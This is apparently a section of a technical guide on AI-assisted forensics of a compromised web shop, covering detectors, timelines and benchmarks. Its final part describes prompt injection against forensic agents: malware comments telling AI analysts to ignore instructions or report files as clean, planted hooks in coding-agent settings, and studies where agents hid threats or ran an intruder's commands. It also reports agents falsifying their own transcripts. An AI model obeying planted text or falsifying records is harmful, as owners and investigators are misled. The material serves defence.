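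In *ShellForge*, Ding (2026) studied what happens when intruders change their code. The ShellForge detector, trained only to detect webshells, combines a script's text, its grammatical structure and simple statistics. On a standard collection it reached 99.4% precision and 99.2% recall. Ding also trained a language model to write new webshells that would get past the detector, and added the successful ones to the detector's training. On the new material, several detectors trained only on the standard collection fell to about 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, while ShellForge reached 98.2% with the additional training. However, the new webshells came from the same generator used in that training, so the result is weaker evidence of how ShellForge would handle other intruders' tricks.

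Ding's more directly useful test measured false alarms on 1,090 scripts from which a language model had removed the harmful behaviour but not the obfuscation. ShellForge flagged 86.24% of them as malicious when its training included no such scripts. Adding such scripts to its training cut that to 2.02% and lowered its F1 score on the standard collection from 99.3 to 98.1. A detector trained without harmless obfuscated code could therefore raise many false alarms on a site full of plugins obfuscated for licence protection.

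Neupane, Ku and Lim, in *A Modular and Model-Agnostic LLM Framework for PHP Webshell Detection*, a 2026 conference paper, tested models small enough for a consumer graphics card. Their program splits long files into overlapping pieces and flags a file if the model flags any piece. The test set had 657 webshells and 657 harmless files. The published percentages imply these numbers of false alarms:

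| Method | Recall | False alarms among 657 harmless files | At the same rate among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 46.58% | 12 | about 365 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.02% | 10 | about 300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with extra training | 99.39% | 128 | about 3,900 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.65% | 0 | unknown, possibly up to 90 |

The extra training led to nine more detected webshells but also 118 more false alarms. Gemini raised no false alarms on 657 files, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.5% could do the same by luck.

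The general-purpose models in these tests came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But the webshells came largely from public collections, so these models may have seen some of them in training, and their scores may overstate how well they would do on an intruder's own code. The test by Kim and colleagues is newer, and models are less likely to have memorised its recent samples, but it measures how well they recover indicators from code in languages other than PHP.

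### Two malicious files among 20,000

Half of the files in Neupane and colleagues' test were webshells. On a real server almost none are, so if a detector had the same error rates there, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

Suppose the shop's 20,000 files include two malicious ones, the webshell in the photograph folder and another that nobody has found yet. A detector has a recall of 95% and flags 1% of harmless files:

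```
malicious files flagged:       2 x 0.95  =    1.9
harmless files flagged:   19,998 x 0.01  =  200
precision:             1.9 / (1.9 + 200) =  about 1%
```

The owner gets about 200 false alarms for two hits. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the shop has far more harmless files for it to flag by mistake. Because precision depends on the mix of files in the test, investigators should compare detectors by the share of harmless files each one flags.

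A detector with 95% recall also has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the two files, if its misses are independent. But an intruder may have hidden both files in the same way, which would make a detector that misses one more likely to miss the other.

Making the detector stricter would reduce the false alarms but might also cause it to miss the second webshell. Removing harmless files before running the detector is a better approach.

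### Setting known-good files aside

The hash comparison described earlier reduces the number of files to check. If 18,600 of the shop's files match the official packages exactly, the investigator can set them aside, leaving 1,400. At the same 1% rate, the detector would then raise about 14 false alarms, few enough for the agent to examine each one closely and for a person to check its reasoning. The agent might even read all 1,400 files, which would give it a chance to find what the detector missed.

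The comparison should use the evidence copy and freshly downloaded packages, because an integrity checker on the compromised server is less trustworthy. Ding cites a US government warning about webshells that evaded the standard integrity checks on Ivanti devices. The comparison should also match full file paths and list every file missing from the packages. Le mentions webshells named `wp-load.php` after a genuine WordPress file, and a check of names alone would miss them.

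Several kinds of file will not match, even if they are harmless:

- **Paid plugins.** There is often no public package. The owner can download the same version from the seller's site and compare that. If the seller has encrypted the code, the agent may be unable to read it, and a matching hash may be the only practical check.
- **Custom code.** Nobody else has a copy of the shop's own theme or payment script. The developer may have one, or the owner may have a backup from before the break-in. Otherwise the agent has to read these files in full.
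- **Edited copies.** A developer or an intruder may have changed a plugin without changing its version number. The hash reveals that the file differs but not why, so the agent should compare it with the official file line by line and read the differences.

A pirated copy of a paid plugin may have the correct version number even though someone has added a webshell. Comparing the file with another download from the same pirate site wouldn't reveal the webshell, because the two copies would match.

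Neupane and colleagues suggest analyzing only files that are new or have changed. This works well if the owner recorded the files' hashes before the break-in and kept them off the server. Modification dates are less reliable.

The shop's footer text has no official version to compare it with, so the agent has to search the database separately for script tags and encoded code.

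## Reconstructing the intrusion from logs, files and the database

Decoding a webshell shows what an intruder could do with it, but not when it arrived, who used it or what else changed. To find that out, the agent builds a timeline, a single list of events from the logs, files and database, sorted by time. Each entry cites the record it came from.

### The shop's timeline

The agent has traced the shop's newest copy of the webshell to the scheduled task, which wrote it at 03:10 on 2 November. It still has to find out how the first copy got there. The owner makes a backup every four weeks, and the one from 18 October already contains the webshell, along with older web logs. From these and the rest of the evidence, the agent reconstructs part of the night of 12 October:

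| Time (UTC) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 01:17:42 | Access log | 203.0.113.44 sends a POST request to the photo-upload form |
| 01:17:43 | File dates in the backup | Modification time of `img_204.php`, the webshell |
| 01:17:51 | Access log | 203.0.113.44 requests `img_204.php` |
| 01:24:10 | Login table in the database | 203.0.113.44 logs in as administrator |
| 01:26:35 | The database's change log | The footer text gains a script tag |
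| 01:31:02 | Disk image | Creation time of the scheduled task's file |

The first record, from the access log, proves little alone because the log does not show what the visitor uploaded. The second, the file's date, gives a time but does not identify the visitor. The third connects them because the same address requested the new file by name eight seconds later, when hardly anyone else could have known it existed. The address also links the login to the upload, although many people can share one address and an intruder can switch to another.

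The footer change is harder to attribute. The shop's software makes every change through one database account, so the change log does not show which visitor made it. If the access log has a request from 203.0.113.44 to the footer editing page at 01:26:35, the intruder probably used the administrator's account. Otherwise, the intruder may have used the webshell to change the text directly in the database, with the password from the configuration file.

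Current versions of MySQL keep a log of database changes for 30 days by default, but MariaDB, a fork of MySQL, leaves this log off by default. Without the log, the agent can compare backups. If the script tag is missing from the 20 September backup but present in the 18 October one, someone added it in those four weeks.

In practice an agent writes a small program that converts every source into the same format and sorts the result, as established tools such as Plaso and Timesketch do. Other investigations can be much larger than the one in the shop. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*, a talk about an agent for Timesketch, describes investigations with hundreds of millions of log records that sometimes take experts weeks.

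### Clocks, time zones and missing logs

Before sorting the records, the agent has to convert their times to one clock:

```
UTC time = recorded time - time-zone offset + seconds the clock was slow
01:24:10 = 03:24:06      - 2 hours          + 4 seconds
```

The second line is the administrator's login. The shop's software records logins in German local time, which was two hours ahead of UTC on 12 October, and the server's clock was four seconds slow. Without the conversion to UTC, the login would appear two hours after the footer change.

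The investigator measured the four-second clock error on 3 November, and it may have been different three weeks earlier. If a filtering service also logged the shop's visitors, the agent can find the same request in both logs and compare the times to calculate the error for that night. Local times without a UTC offset can also be ambiguous. German clocks went back an hour on 25 October, so 02:30 occurred twice that day.

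Apache normally logs the time a request arrived, whereas nginx logs the time it finished. On an nginx server, the log entry for a slow upload can therefore have a later timestamp than the file the upload created.

Matching events by both time and details is safer than matching by time alone. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had to use both when they built a test from a public collection of attack logs for *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. The documented attack times often differed by seconds from the times in the logs, so the researchers searched near each documented time for matching file names, process numbers, addresses and other identifiers.

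Old logs may be missing because servers rotate their logs, which means they regularly start a new file, compress the older ones and delete the oldest. Searching only `access.log` covers just the newest file. The shop's server keeps 14 days of web logs, so on 3 November they go back to 20 October. The backup supplies 4 to 18 October, which leaves a gap of about two days. The agent should list the first and last entry of each log before it searches. Otherwise it may report that nobody uploaded a file on a day for which no log exists.

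### Forged dates

Most Linux servers store four dates for each file, and some are easier to forge than others:

| Date | When the system updates it | Can an ordinary command set it to any value? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | When a program reads the file, though many servers update it less often | Yes |
| Modification | When the contents change | Yes, with `touch` |
| Change | When the contents, permissions, owner or other dates change | No |
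| Creation | When the file first appears on this disk | No |

If the shop's scheduled task had also disguised the webshell's age, its dates might look like this:

```
Modify: 2020-05-04 11:20:00
Change: 2026-11-02 03:10:00
Birth:  2026-11-02 03:10:00
```

"Birth" is the creation time, which here is six years after the modification time. Unpacking a plugin archive can cause the same mismatch, but it usually creates many files within seconds of each other, all of which match the official package. A single PHP file with this mismatch in a folder of photographs is much more suspicious.

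An intruder with full control of the server can also forge the other two dates, for instance by changing the system clock before creating a file. The creation time resets when a hosting company copies the site to a new disk, so it gives a minimum age for the file, unless the intruder forged that date.

The operator at anchor.host used Claude Code to investigate one site where files had forged modification times. The agent compared those times with the files' creation times and the access logs, and estimated that the intruder had installed the malicious files at least 18 months earlier. The operator does not describe an independent check of that estimate.

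### What a search of files alone can miss

The card skimmer that the operator at anchor.host missed twice also got in through an upload function, this time in a plugin for WooCommerce, the shop software for WordPress. The plugin took its list of permitted file types from the visitor's request, so anyone could upload a PHP script and run it. The intruder used this to add 174 KB of obfuscated JavaScript that copied card numbers, security codes and billing addresses. The script was disguised as Facebook's visitor-tracking code.

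On 12 February 2026 the operator deleted the malicious files, fixed the plugin and reset the passwords. The skimmer had been loaded from three places on the site, and both audits missed the one in the database because they covered only files. The skimmer was on the site for 92 days, so it must have arrived in December, well before the first audit. The operator describes the audits as their own work and doesn't credit an agent. The case is therefore evidence about the scope of a search, and an agent that checked only files would also have missed the loader in the database.

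The operator documented several hiding places across the company's sites:

| Hiding place | What it did | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Footer settings of a code-snippet plugin | Loaded the skimmer on the shop's pages | Search the database for scripts |
| WordPress's own files | Loaded further malicious code through an added line | Compare hashes with the official files |
| Files with ordinary names, such as `formvalidator.php` | Let the intruder back in; another, `IPv6-cron.php`, contacted a command-and-control server on every request | List files that belong to no official package |
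| `db.php`, an optional file that WordPress loads automatically | Ran code from inside a zip archive disguised as a plugin's backup | Read the file and unpack the archive it opens |
| User roles | Gave ordinary subscribers administrator's rights | Compare each role's rights with the defaults |

The first and last were in the database. The `db.php` file also undid partial repairs. If someone reinstalled WordPress but left that file in place, it altered the new copy at the next page load.

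After these cases, the operator wrote a scan for code in the database's settings, widgets and snippets. In the shop, an agent could start with a similar search and then compare the current database with the September backup. The comparison would reveal an encoded script that a search for script tags would miss, but the agent would have to distinguish it from four weeks or more of ordinary edits and orders.

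### CyberSleuth: reconstructing an attack from network traffic

Researchers have tested how well agents reconstruct attacks, though often with better evidence than the shop has. *CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a packet capture, a recording of the messages between an attacker and an online service. The agent had to identify the service, then give the exact CVE number of the vulnerability, which identifies it in a public catalogue. It then had to decide whether the attack had succeeded, and it also wrote a report. The order matters because an agent that misidentifies the service will look for the wrong flaw.

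The researchers compared three designs:

- **Single Agent.** The model receives a one-line summary of every packet and opens packets one at a time.
- **Tshark Expert Agent.** The main model receives a list of connections and asks a second model, in plain language, to examine them. The second model finds and runs the right commands in tshark, a program that reads packet captures.
- **Flow Reporter Agent.** A second model summarises each connection before the investigation starts. The main model works from those summaries and cannot go back to the recording.

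All three had the same memory design, with a short queue for the latest steps and a database for summaries of earlier findings. At each step, the agent retrieved the ten most relevant summaries. They also shared a web-search tool that read the top ten results and condensed them into one report. The model was prompted to search for the service and type of attack, and to leave out CVE numbers because even large models invent them.

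A long recording does not fit into a model's input, so the Flow Reporter divides the available space among the connections:

```
share of connection i  =  budget x sqrt(length of i) / sum of all sqrt(length)
space it receives      =  the smaller of its share and its length
```

Suppose two connections, of 40,000 and 400 tokens, share a budget of 10,000 tokens in proportion to the square roots of their lengths. The square roots are 200 and 20, so the connections get about 9,091 and 909 tokens, and the short one fits completely. If the shares were proportional to length, the short connection would get only 99 tokens, and a brief attack might be cut out. The agent shortens long connections by removing the middle, so it can still miss an attack there.

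Twenty of the 30 cases came from an earlier test by De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CFA-Bench*. They had run services in containers, attacked them through known flaws and recorded the traffic. The best of their own agents found the right CVE in only 14% of runs. With the same model, GPT-4o, the new designs did better:

| Correct answers, 20 cases | CFA-Bench agent | Single Agent | Tshark Expert | Flow Reporter |
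|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 42% | 45% | 58% | 67% |
| Exact CVE | 14% | 28% | 35% | 45% |
| Whether the attack succeeded | 13% | 47% | 48% | 62% |

The Single Agent often had trouble navigating the packets and needed 18 steps on average, compared with about five for the Flow Reporter. In the Tshark Expert design, the main model gave vague instructions such as "explore the HTTP traffic", and the second model returned little information. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the Flow Reporter's score for the CVE from 45% to 68%. The better design therefore accounts for more than half of the full rise from 14% to 68%, and the newer model for the rest. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, reached 67%.

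For the last ten cases, Fumero and colleagues used five flaws published in 2025 and attacked both vulnerable and patched versions of the services. With GPT-5, the agent, now called CyberSleuth, found the right CVE in eight of the ten cases, the reported 80%. In nine, it correctly judged whether the attack had succeeded. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, and several cases share a flaw. On ten recordings of ordinary browsing, the agent reported no attacks except possible password guessing in two, where the researchers had deliberately typed wrong passwords.

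Twenty-five volunteers also rated reports on four of the 2025 cases. The average scores out of 5 were 4.33 for completeness, 4.23 for usefulness and 4.31 for logical coherence. The researchers call the volunteers experts, but 12 of them rated their own expertise as low and only five as high. The volunteers saw only reports from the agent's successful investigations, so their scores do not show whether a reader would notice a wrong conclusion in a convincing report.

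The task was easier than a real investigation because it assumed that the traffic was decrypted, the attacker used a known vulnerability, and all unrelated traffic had been removed. Few small shops record their traffic. Fumero and colleagues also looked at the services' own logs, which they did not give to the agent, and found explicit traces of the attack in only nine of the 30 cases. An agent with only those logs could hardly have reached the same scores.

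Researchers can disagree even about the correct answers. De Santis and colleagues list one recorded attack on an Apache server as successful, while Fumero and colleagues list the same one as failed.

In another trial on traffic from infected Windows computers, CyberSleuth correctly identified the victim in nine of ten recordings but invented the address of the command-and-control server in two.

### Tests on system logs

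Tests on logs cover what happens after the intruder gets in, when there may be no recording of the traffic. AuditBench, the test that Anand and colleagues published in June 2026, uses audit logs, in which the operating system records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. It has 51 scenarios, 25 from the researchers' own machines and 26 from the public collection. The models had to do one of four things:

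- decide whether an alert was a real attack;
- find a persistence mechanism, such as a scheduled task or a new account;
- find lateral movement, meaning the intruder's moves to other machines;
- find stolen data leaving the machine.

Raw audit logs are enormous, with more than a million lines for some scenarios of a few minutes. The researchers therefore also tested a compact version that reduces the log to links such as "this program wrote that file". The results below come from the compact version and combine both sets of scenarios:

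| Model | Persistence mechanisms found, out of 9 | False reports of persistence | Harmless pieces of log called attacks, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 42 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 25 | 133 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 18 | 24 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost every persistence mechanism, but five of every six it reported were false. Of 19 false alarms shared by at least four models, 18 relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One was a harmless scheduled task called `clear_logs`. In the shop, an agent might similarly wrongly flag a maintenance script because of its name.

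Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so a second model may help filter them out. More specific instructions, with examples of attacks and of common harmless activity, also helped in most cases. For GPT-5 mini, they raised the F1 score for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58. An investigator could likewise tell the agent which scheduled tasks and plugins the shop's owner knows about.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also chose short stretches of log around each event, often only 20 seconds long, and gave the models no tools. The test therefore measures how well a model reads a log, which is only part of finding an intrusion in three weeks of records. Wang and colleagues come closer to that task by letting agents search whole disk copies. *DiagChain* (2026) asks agents to list the steps of an attack in order, with evidence, and examines how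 the attack's length and irrelevant records affect the results.

Other tests give much higher scores. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that an agent called Clouseau reached an average F1 score of 99.78% over 21 scenarios, some of them from the public collection that Anand and colleagues also used. Clouseau starts from one suspicious event and traces the attack from it. The tasks, tools and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but an owner who hasn't yet found a suspicious event shouldn't expect a score like that.

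### Transcripts from the intruder's own agent

Some intruders now use agents too, and the agents may leave a record of their work on the server. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex normally save each session in the user's home folder. A saved session can contain the user's prompts, the commands the agent ran and their output. It can therefore give investigators information that a web log lacks, including the intruder's stated aim.

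OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 such sessions from early 2026. An intruder had broken into a server and run Claude and Codex there to attack other organisations. The server's owner downloaded the intruder's whole working folder before cleaning the machine. The researchers had Claude write a program to sort the sessions because there were so many.

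The sessions documented break-ins at at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The intruder often gave only a vague order such as "recon this" and left the details to Claude. The intruder also asked Claude to edit a CV containing their full name and location. Claude estimated the dollar value of the stolen data, but the sessions did not confirm that the intruder made money from it. Such an estimate is evidence of what the intruder wanted, but investigators need evidence from the victims' systems to confirm the theft itself.

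Some of the Claude files really were months older than the break-in, because the intruder had copied the whole installation from a software developer's server. Someone had compromised that server on 2 February 2026, and the intruder moved the installation to another machine on 16 February. The earliest sessions were the developer's harmless work on websites. OALABS could separate the developer's activity from the intruder's only after putting the sessions in chronological order. Treating every session as the intruder's would have led an investigator to accuse the developer.

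There may be no transcript of the intruder's sessions with the agent. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) describes one case in which only the intruder's standing instructions to the agent, its settings, tools and output were recovered. These still revealed the purpose, because the instructions described how to collect and test stolen credentials, and the settings listed 121 kinds of command as approved in advance. Forensic products have begun to collect such material routinely. Binalyze's *AI Sessions* documents a macOS collector that lists when an agent ran, in which project and how many tools it used.

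The owner's agents leave transcripts too. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) examines what several coding agents store on a machine and treats it as something attackers may search for. If the shop's developer used such an agent on the server, the investigator should check its transcripts for passwords the intruder could have read.

Transcripts, like any file an intruder could edit, need checking against other records. METR found that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. Logs on machines that the intruder never controlled are the best check.

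### Plausible and proven entry points

One of the Tshark Expert Agent's failed runs in the CyberSleuth study shows how an investigation can lead to a convincing but false entry point. The target was an Apache web server. The agent noticed requests that reached outside the permitted folder to read system files, but it failed to identify the server software. It searched the web for this general type of attack, found flaws in several unrelated products, and chose one in Cisco ASA, a firewall. It then found that the server had returned password files, and treated this as confirmation. The files did show that the attack had worked, but similar attacks on many other products would have left the same evidence.

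Finding a weakness that existed at the time also doesn't prove that the attacker used it. The operator at anchor.host counted more than 55 compromised sites with stolen credentials, more than 40 with outdated plugins, more than 30 with flaws in plugins' upload functions and more than 25 with attacks on a file-manager plugin. These counts add up to more than 150, but the operator reports a total of more than 85 compromised sites. Many sites therefore probably had several possible entry points, and closing the first one found would have left the others open.

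An agent may also stop once a problem seems solved. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a user who complained to OpenAI's Codex about loud fans. Codex slowed the processor, which reduced the noise, but a cryptocurrency miner that an intruder had installed kept running.

For the shop, the evidence for the upload form has several parts:

1. The form was open to visitors on 12 October.
2. A test on a sealed copy confirms that it accepts PHP files.
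3. The access log has an upload from 203.0.113.44, and the webshell's date is one second later.
4. The same address then opened the webshell.
5. The logs and older backups contain no earlier trace of an intruder.

The first two make the form a possible entry point. The third and fourth make it very likely that the intruder used the form. The fifth is needed before anyone can call the form the first way in, and it is only as reliable as the surviving logs.

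Suppose now that the October backup had contained no web logs. The agent should then write "unknown" and add what it does know:

```
Entry point:      Unknown.
Candidates:       A. Photo-upload form. It accepts PHP files (tested on a copy).
                  B. Administrator's password, stolen before the login at 01:24:10.
Favours A:        The webshell's modification time, 01:17:43, is before the login.
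Weakness:         An intruder could have forged that time, and the backup
                  does not preserve the creation time.
Missing:          Web logs for 12 October.
Could settle it:  The filtering service's log for that night.
Until then:       Fix the form and replace the password.
```

This answer is more useful than "unknown" because the owner can act on both candidates and knows which record to ask for. The agent's instructions should explicitly allow it. In the tests by Fumero and colleagues, the Single Agent tended to call an attack unsuccessful when it found too little evidence.

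Even with the complete timeline, the agent can conclude only that the intruder had access by 12 October. The logs from 20 September to 4 October no longer exist, so an earlier visit may have left no trace. The owner therefore cannot assume that the September backup is clean just because it is older than the webshell.

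## When the evidence contains text meant to mislead the agent

The intruder wrote much of what the agent reads on a compromised server, and may have written some of it to mislead the agent. For example, a webshell could contain a comment telling AI analysts to report the file as clean. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the agent obeys, the owner may reopen a shop that the intruder still controls.

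### How planted text reaches the agent

A language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one sequence of text. Training teaches it to follow its operator and not the evidence, but nothing in its design keeps instructions and evidence apart, so it may follow instructions planted in the evidence. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a website's form, is a similar problem. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but Breitinger and colleagues point out that language models offer no such separation.

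| Where the text is | Who can write it | When the shop's agent would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, browser names and attempted usernames in logs | Anyone on the internet | While searching the access log |
| Comments and text strings in scripts | Whoever planted or edited the script | While decoding the webshell |
| File names | Anyone who can upload or create a file | While listing the photograph folder |
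| Database text, such as reviews and order notes | Any customer | While searching for script tags |
| Commands in scheduled tasks | An intruder with access to the server | While looking for persistence mechanisms |
| Replies from outside servers | Whoever runs the server | While looking up a suspicious address |

An attacker can plant the text in the first row without breaking in. A visitor's program can send any text as its browser name, and the server may log it regardless of its content. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, note that a single request can therefore carry both an attack and text meant to make a model overlook that attack.

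Planted text can also make a false claim without giving an instruction, for example that a security firm has already checked a file. Filters that search for instructions will miss it. Such claims don't always mislead the agent, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

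A person checking the same file may not see the text. White letters on a white page are invisible in a PDF viewer, but a program that extracts the text will pass them to the model.

### Settings files that an agent loads by itself

Coding agents look for certain files in the folder where they start. Some contain project instructions, which the harness adds to the model's prompt. Others contain settings, which can change permissions, start tool servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) or define hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically, for instance at the start of a session. A planted hook is more dangerous than a planted comment because it can run without the model being fooled.

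Developers keep these files with a project so that the whole team has the same set-up. On a compromised server, the intruder may have written them. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that added such files to every code repository its victims could change. Opening an infected folder in Claude Code or Gemini could start a program that stole credentials. For Cursor, another coding tool, the worm planted an instruction asking the model to run the program. *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (Zscaler, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response to this wave of attacks.

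Researchers had already found ways for an untrusted folder to exploit Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, reported the first three problems below, and Adversa AI's *TrustFall* lists the fourth:

| Problem | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|
| Hooks ran after a general trust prompt that did not mention them | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| The folder's tool servers started before the user answered the prompt (CVE-2025-59536) | Version 1.0.111 waits for the answer |
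| A setting sent the user's API key to another machine before the user answered (CVE-2026-21852) | Version 2.0.65 contacts no model before the answer |
| A setting skipped the prompt (CVE-2026-33068) | Version 2.1.53 blocks this |

Other vendors fixed related flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that prompt injection could lead to code execution in Cursor versions before 2.5. In version 0.39.1 of its agent, Gemini CLI, Google made the list of permitted tools apply even in the mode that skips approvals.

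These fixes do not make it safe to trust a hostile folder. In spring 2026, Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI started a folder's tool servers as soon as the user trusted it. Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw because it regards trusting a folder as consent to the folder's whole configuration. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, one approval also covers every later change to the folder.

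An investigator should therefore never mark an evidence folder as trusted. Automated runs need particular care, because Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs without a user. The evidence should also be kept outside the empty folder where the harness starts, because Claude Code can load instruction files from subfolders it reads. In the two-machine arrangement described earlier, the harness receives the evidence only as command output and never opens the evidence folder.

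A search on the sealed machine can list the commonest of these files:

```
find /evidence -name '.claude' -o -name '.gemini' -o -name '.cursor' \
  -o -name '.vscode' -o -name '.mcp.json' -o -name 'CLAUDE.md' -o -name 'AGENTS.md'
```

Hades looked for the files of 14 AI tools, so the list is incomplete. Any matches are evidence too, and the investigator should read them as plain text. If the shop's developer downloads the site and opens it in a coding agent, a planted hook could infect the developer's laptop and give the intruder a new way in.

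### Malware written for AI analysts

In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malware sample with an embedded instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The sample looked like a prototype, and the instruction failed on some of the models the researchers tested. A year later, similar text was appearing in working malware.

Zscaler describes Python packages from the Hades campaign that began with an instruction to report them as clean. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) covers a Mac backdoor with 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. The messages were meant to make an agent abandon its analysis. Neither report includes a test of whether the text worked.

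Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, did run such a test, on a package from the same family as Hades. The file opened with text about weapons, apparently to trigger a provider's safety filter before the model reached the malicious code. Cohen submitted it to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation:

| Model | Result |
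|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode |
| Gemini | Blocked through the programming interface, but identified the malware in the chatbot |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a self-run Qwen | Identified both the planted text and the malicious code |

In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. If the harness counts the missing answer as "nothing found", the malware goes undetected. Cohen and Zscaler recommend sending refused files for further examination. In the shop, the harness could record such a file as "not analysed" and pass it to a self-run model or a person.

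The result comes from one file in June 2026, and providers often adjust their filters. It still shows that text in real malware can stop an analysis, although none of these reports describes an investigation that missed an intruder as a result.

### The Black Hat Asia study

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) showed what planted text can do when an agent controls a forensic tool. Nakajima connected an agent to Velociraptor, which collects evidence from many computers and can also run commands on them. He then asked the agent to look for persistence mechanisms and suspicious network connections on a compromised Windows machine.

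The planted text was in a scheduled task's command or an outside server's reply. It imitated the punctuation that marks the end of a tool's output, so the model could fail to recognize what followed as evidence. Security specialists had often assumed that such structured formats resist prompt injection.

Nakajima showed that the agent could hide the malicious task by reporting no threat, or mislead the investigator by reporting a legitimate Windows task as malicious. With administrator rights in Velociraptor, it could also run the intruder's program, attack a connected Linux machine and send data out.

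Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding, with 50 trials for each combination of model and request:

| Request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict answer format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The strict format required the agent to state whether anything was suspicious and to list its reasons, indicators and notable tasks. The misleading text succeeded much less often with this format, but no successes in 50 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 6%. The request also contained a sample answer that described the machine as suspicious, which may have pushed the models towards the right answer.

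The abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), lists Velociraptor, which can connect to agents, and Timesketch, which offers AI summaries, among the forensic tools that now use language models. It extends the risk to any forensic tool connected to an autonomous agent. The demonstrations covered only Velociraptor, but the broader claim is plausible because other tools also pass an intruder's text to a model.

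Nakajima recommends limited privileges, a strict answer format and human review. Velociraptor's "investigator" role blocks the dangerous commands, but the agent can still hide evidence or report a harmless task as malicious. With the suggested checklist, reviewers check whether an answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands or strays from the assigned work. A false "no threat" would pass all three checks, so the reviewer also has to look at the evidence.

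### What read-only access and isolation still allow

For an agent with full access to a live server, a harmful command is usually the worst outcome, followed by leaked secrets and then a false verdict. In a sealed investigation the order reverses, because the usual controls do least against a false verdict:

| Consequence | Effect of read-only access | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | None | None |
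| Leaked secrets | None | Blocks direct transfers, but a hosted model's provider still receives the output |
| Harmful command | Protects the evidence, but not the agent's notes | Confines the damage to the sealed machine |

Breitinger and colleagues got a false answer from an agent that had read-only tools. They put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, with a note, written as if by an automatic classifier, that identified the animals as triceratops. When they asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the agent answered no. It cited the note, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake.

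In a second experiment, the researchers gave the agent a tool for writing files. The agent followed instructions in another planted note, searched for a folder it could write to, and saved a false warning there that the disk image was corrupt. The shop's agent has a writable folder for its notes, so it could do the same. A colleague who believed the warning might then discard good evidence.

Like the web request described earlier, each of these was a single run with a small model. In wider testing, the attacks often failed because the agent never found or opened the note. Approval prompts gave weak protection against harmful actions because there were many prompts and one click could allow every tool.

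### Defences and their measured effect

Pandey and Bhujang compared several defences with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For each combination of attack, defence and task, they used 200 artificial log entries and planted misleading text in the 120 that were malicious. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

They tried four kinds of text. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked, and text disguised as encoded data never did. Text that claimed to come from a security administrator (forged authority) was the most effective against labelling. Text that imitated the end of the log (forged structure) was the most effective against summaries. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

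| Defence | Average over all attacks and tasks | Forged authority, labelling | Forged structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Evidence marked as data | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked, with only fixed answers allowed | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages look better than they should because they include the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the average over the three tasks fell from about half to just under a quarter.

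**Marking evidence as data.** The harness puts each field between tags and labels the contents as untrusted for the model. This helped much more against forged authority than against forged structure, perhaps because text that imitates the end of a log can also imitate the tags. Spotlighting, a 2024 marking method cited by Breitinger and colleagues, cut successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%. An attacker who learns a fixed marker can copy it, so the harness should generate a random one for each file. Marking also leaves false claims in the evidence, and the model may accept them because it still has to read them.

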